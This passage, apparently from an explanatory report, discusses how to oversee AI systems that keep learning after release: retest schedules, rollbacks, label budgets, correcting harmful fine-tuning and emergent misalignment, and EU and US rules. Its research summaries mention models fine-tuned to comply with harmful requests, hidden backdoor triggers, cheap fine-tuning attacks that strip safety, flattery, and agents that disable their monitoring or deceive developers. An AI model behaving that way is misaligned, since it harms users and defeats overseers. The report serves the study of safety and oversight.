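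They could also limit how much a system learns before its next test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping before forecasts become unreliable, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatic retesting once behavior has moved too far from the tested version. But when there are more updates to test, the tests will probably miss more harmful ones. Composer's five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 updates a year. If one update in 100 is harmful and tests catch 95% of those, roughly one harmful update is released every year. With the same rates and four releases a year, a harmful one would be missed about once in 500 years. A small update is probably less likely to be harmful than a major release, but tests that are good enough for a few releases may still miss too many harmful updates when there are thousands.

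A monitor could also trigger a rollback, which restores an earlier version and discards everything the system has learned since. If overseers took 30 days to find a fault, they would lose 30 days of good lessons along with the bad one. A log of what the system learned and when would let the developer return to the last good version and repeat the training without the examples that caused the fault. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other machines that act in the world, recommends version control and regression testing (repeating old tests to check that nothing has become worse) for learning that changes weights. It also recommends recording which version was running during each experience and whether a person stepped in. These measures would not remove lessons that other copies have already picked up.

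Readable memory allows a more precise repair, because a developer can delete the bad note and keep the rest. For lessons stored in weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking the internal mechanisms behind safe behavior. If researchers had identified, say, 50 features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the model's answers changed. However, current methods for finding such features rely on the model staying the same.

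### Cost and other objections

Testing after every learning step would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it is infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose testing a sample of learning paths before release and forecasting the rest, which could greatly reduce the amount of testing. In the office example, 500 copies with 20 pauses each and 3,000 test prompts per pause would produce 30 million answers. Giving the same test to a million personal assistants every day would produce 3 billion answers a day. The sandbox also requires simulated employers, whose conversations could easily take more computation than the tests.

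Pacchiardi and colleagues reply to several other possible objections. Existing output filters may not be enough, because they can miss new abilities or catch them too late. Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become, but those tests don't account for what a particular copy has experienced since. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether a general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and hidden stable states, and that today's systems with memory are a good place to start. That is a good reason to do the research, but not yet to rely on the forecasts. The researchers also acknowledge that developers would adopt all these measures voluntarily.

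### More time for each label

If a model can learn from fewer examples, overseers could spend more time checking each one. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of human review. If a model needs a million labels (judgments of whether an answer is good), reviewers have 36 seconds for each, enough to read 150 words at 250 words a minute. If it needs only 10,000 labels, they have an hour for each, enough to read a long report and check its main figures against the sources.

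One long review of an answer isn't always better than many short ones. In the same 10,000 hours, 100 people could each spend 36 seconds on every one of the 10,000 answers. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will almost never be wrong. But their mistakes aren't independent when a wrong answer looks right. If finding a program's security flaw takes 20 minutes, all 100 people will miss it in 36 seconds.

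In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off on questions with two possible answers. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a less reliable one from a small model costs 10 cents. They looked for the best mix at each budget, training Llama 3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
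|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying cheap labels worked better only when the budget was too small for enough good ones. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad knowledge test, 256 good labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, while even 1,024 didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten good labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose couldn't find a budget at which cheap labels helped it. These results support the case for careful labels, but the models mostly knew the answers already, and a small model's errors may differ from a hurried person's.

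Overseers can also save time by choosing what to label. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which a language model labels most of the data and people correct the cases it probably got wrong. When Mallen and Belrose used the high-quality labels for the questions the model was least sure about, accuracy at the $257 budget rose from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

The argument is weaker once a system learns on the job. Ten thousand copies doing 100 tasks a day have a million experiences a day, and no review team can spend an hour on each. The developer could let the system learn only from experiences that someone has reviewed. That would be unaffordable if the system needed a million reviewed experiences, but possible if it needed 10,000. A sample-efficient system could therefore work under one of the strictest limits on learning, though a competitor's system that learned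 from everything might improve faster.

Even an hour won't be enough to judge some work, such as a business plan whose results take a year to appear. When a system needs only ten examples, one mistaken or malicious label affects a tenth of what it learns from.

### Correcting a model with a few examples

Some experiments suggest that overseers can undo the effects of harmful fine-tuning with very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model on a single corrective example, a refusal to explain how to get around security checks, repeated ten times. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

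| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one corrective example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The correction also worked when the harmful behavior depended on a hidden trigger, and it barely affected the models' other skills. After ordinary training on database queries, GPT-4.1 had begun to answer 12.4% of harmful requests. Ten corrective examples, again the service's minimum, brought that rate back to zero.

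An algorithm had picked the single example from 256 candidates, so the method needed more data than one refusal. Zhang and colleagues explain its success by showing that harmful and corrective training push the weights in nearly opposite directions, and that the correction involves only a few directions. The models had learned to refuse before the harmful training, and that training seems to have suppressed the behavior without erasing it. Restoring a suppressed behavior is probably much easier than teaching a new value.

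*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on harmless data can reverse broad misalignment, even if the data are unrelated to ethics. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), retraining partly or fully reversed the harm in every model except the smallest one trained on code, which became worse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that repairs were often partial and made models slightly less useful.

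A system that learns quickly from corrections can also learn quickly from harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that made a GPT model unsafe with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The developer of a fixed model can test it after the final change and before release, but if a system keeps learning after release, a customer can undo the developer's corrections.

A model may also learn less from a correction than its overseers intended. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on database queries and 1,500 harmful examples, and the model then answered 62% of harmful requests. One repair method cut this to 6% when it used the same prompt format as the harmful fine-tuning. When the repair used a different format, the model still answered 53% of harmful requests in that format, and its accuracy on database queries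 was 4% instead of 61%. The correction depended on the prompt format, which users can change.

Guo and colleagues' own method was less sensitive to this mismatch. It trains the damaged model to imitate its original version on harmful requests and its fine-tuned version on everything else. In the mismatched case, the repaired model answered 28% of harmful requests, compared with 19% for the original model in that format, and kept most of its skill with databases. The method requires a saved copy of the safe model, which is another reason to keep earlier versions.

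Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained Claude to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled its tests. Claude misbehaved less in those tests but did no better on separate audits, so the training had made the tests less informative without making the model much safer. Anthropic then trained it on examples in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples gave the same improvement as 28 times as much test-like data, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. This strongly supports choosing examples carefully, though 3 million tokens is still thousands of conversations.

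The benefit of good examples doesn't always carry over to new situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents meant to encourage either good or bad behavior. The choice of documents affected the models' behavior on tests that resembled them, but barely affected it in ordinary chats. When the models worked as agents, neither set made a measurable difference.

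### What researchers expect

The forum series on continual learning includes a survey answered by ten AI safety researchers. One asked to keep their answers private, and some skipped questions. Eight of nine expected agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early, highly capable agents significantly. Five of seven put the chance of such agents being widespread within three years below 50%.

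Respondents agreed on little. Their answers all fell on the same side of the midpoint on only three of the 18 numerical questions. On one of those three, everyone expected continual learning to give attackers more ways to corrupt a model through training. Asked about benefits, respondents suggested that small faults might become easier to fix and that overseers could steer a system by adding labeled examples of good and bad behavior to its memory.

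The survey is useful mainly as a list of views. Only seven people answered the question about changing goals, and even if they had been a random sample, three out of seven would be consistent with anywhere from about 10% to 80% of the field.

### Rules for systems that change

The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, that keep learning after they are sold. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback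 loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next.

A hiring tool that learns from managers' decisions might gradually rank older applicants lower. If the provider planned for the tool to learn but not for this result, the change should count as a substantial modification. The rule on feedback loops also applies, because the tool's rankings influence the decisions it learns from. But someone has to notice the change first, and providers of hiring tools normally carry out the assessment themselves. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

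For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines use compute to judge how much a model has changed. A company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A major retraining would meet this threshold, but a model that learns quickly could change substantially without reaching it. CLaaS used only a hundred conversations, a tiny fraction of what the model's original training took, to change how a model responded to manipulation.

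The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter procedure for medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Suppose a program that looks for tumors in scans is retrained on images from new hospitals and begins to miss small ones. The tests in the plan should catch this before the update reaches patients, provided those tests include enough small tumors. The procedure suits products with one purpose and a measurable standard. A general-purpose assistant could learn almost anything from its users, so its developer couldn't list the changes in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to add monitoring after approval and standardized tests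 while a medical device is learning.

State laws in the US focus on serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

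These laws would cover an agent that had learned to disable its monitoring, if the developer discovered this and the added danger was great enough. They would probably not cover flattery like GPT-4o's or a gradual decline in refusals. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so shortening it would not speed up detection. At Composer's pace, a system could go through 72 versions before a report was due in California. California also requires a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it largely lets developers decide which changes are substantial.

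The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long their findings remain valid and what would trigger a new test. For a system that keeps learning, it would be better to state that period as a number of interactions than as a date.
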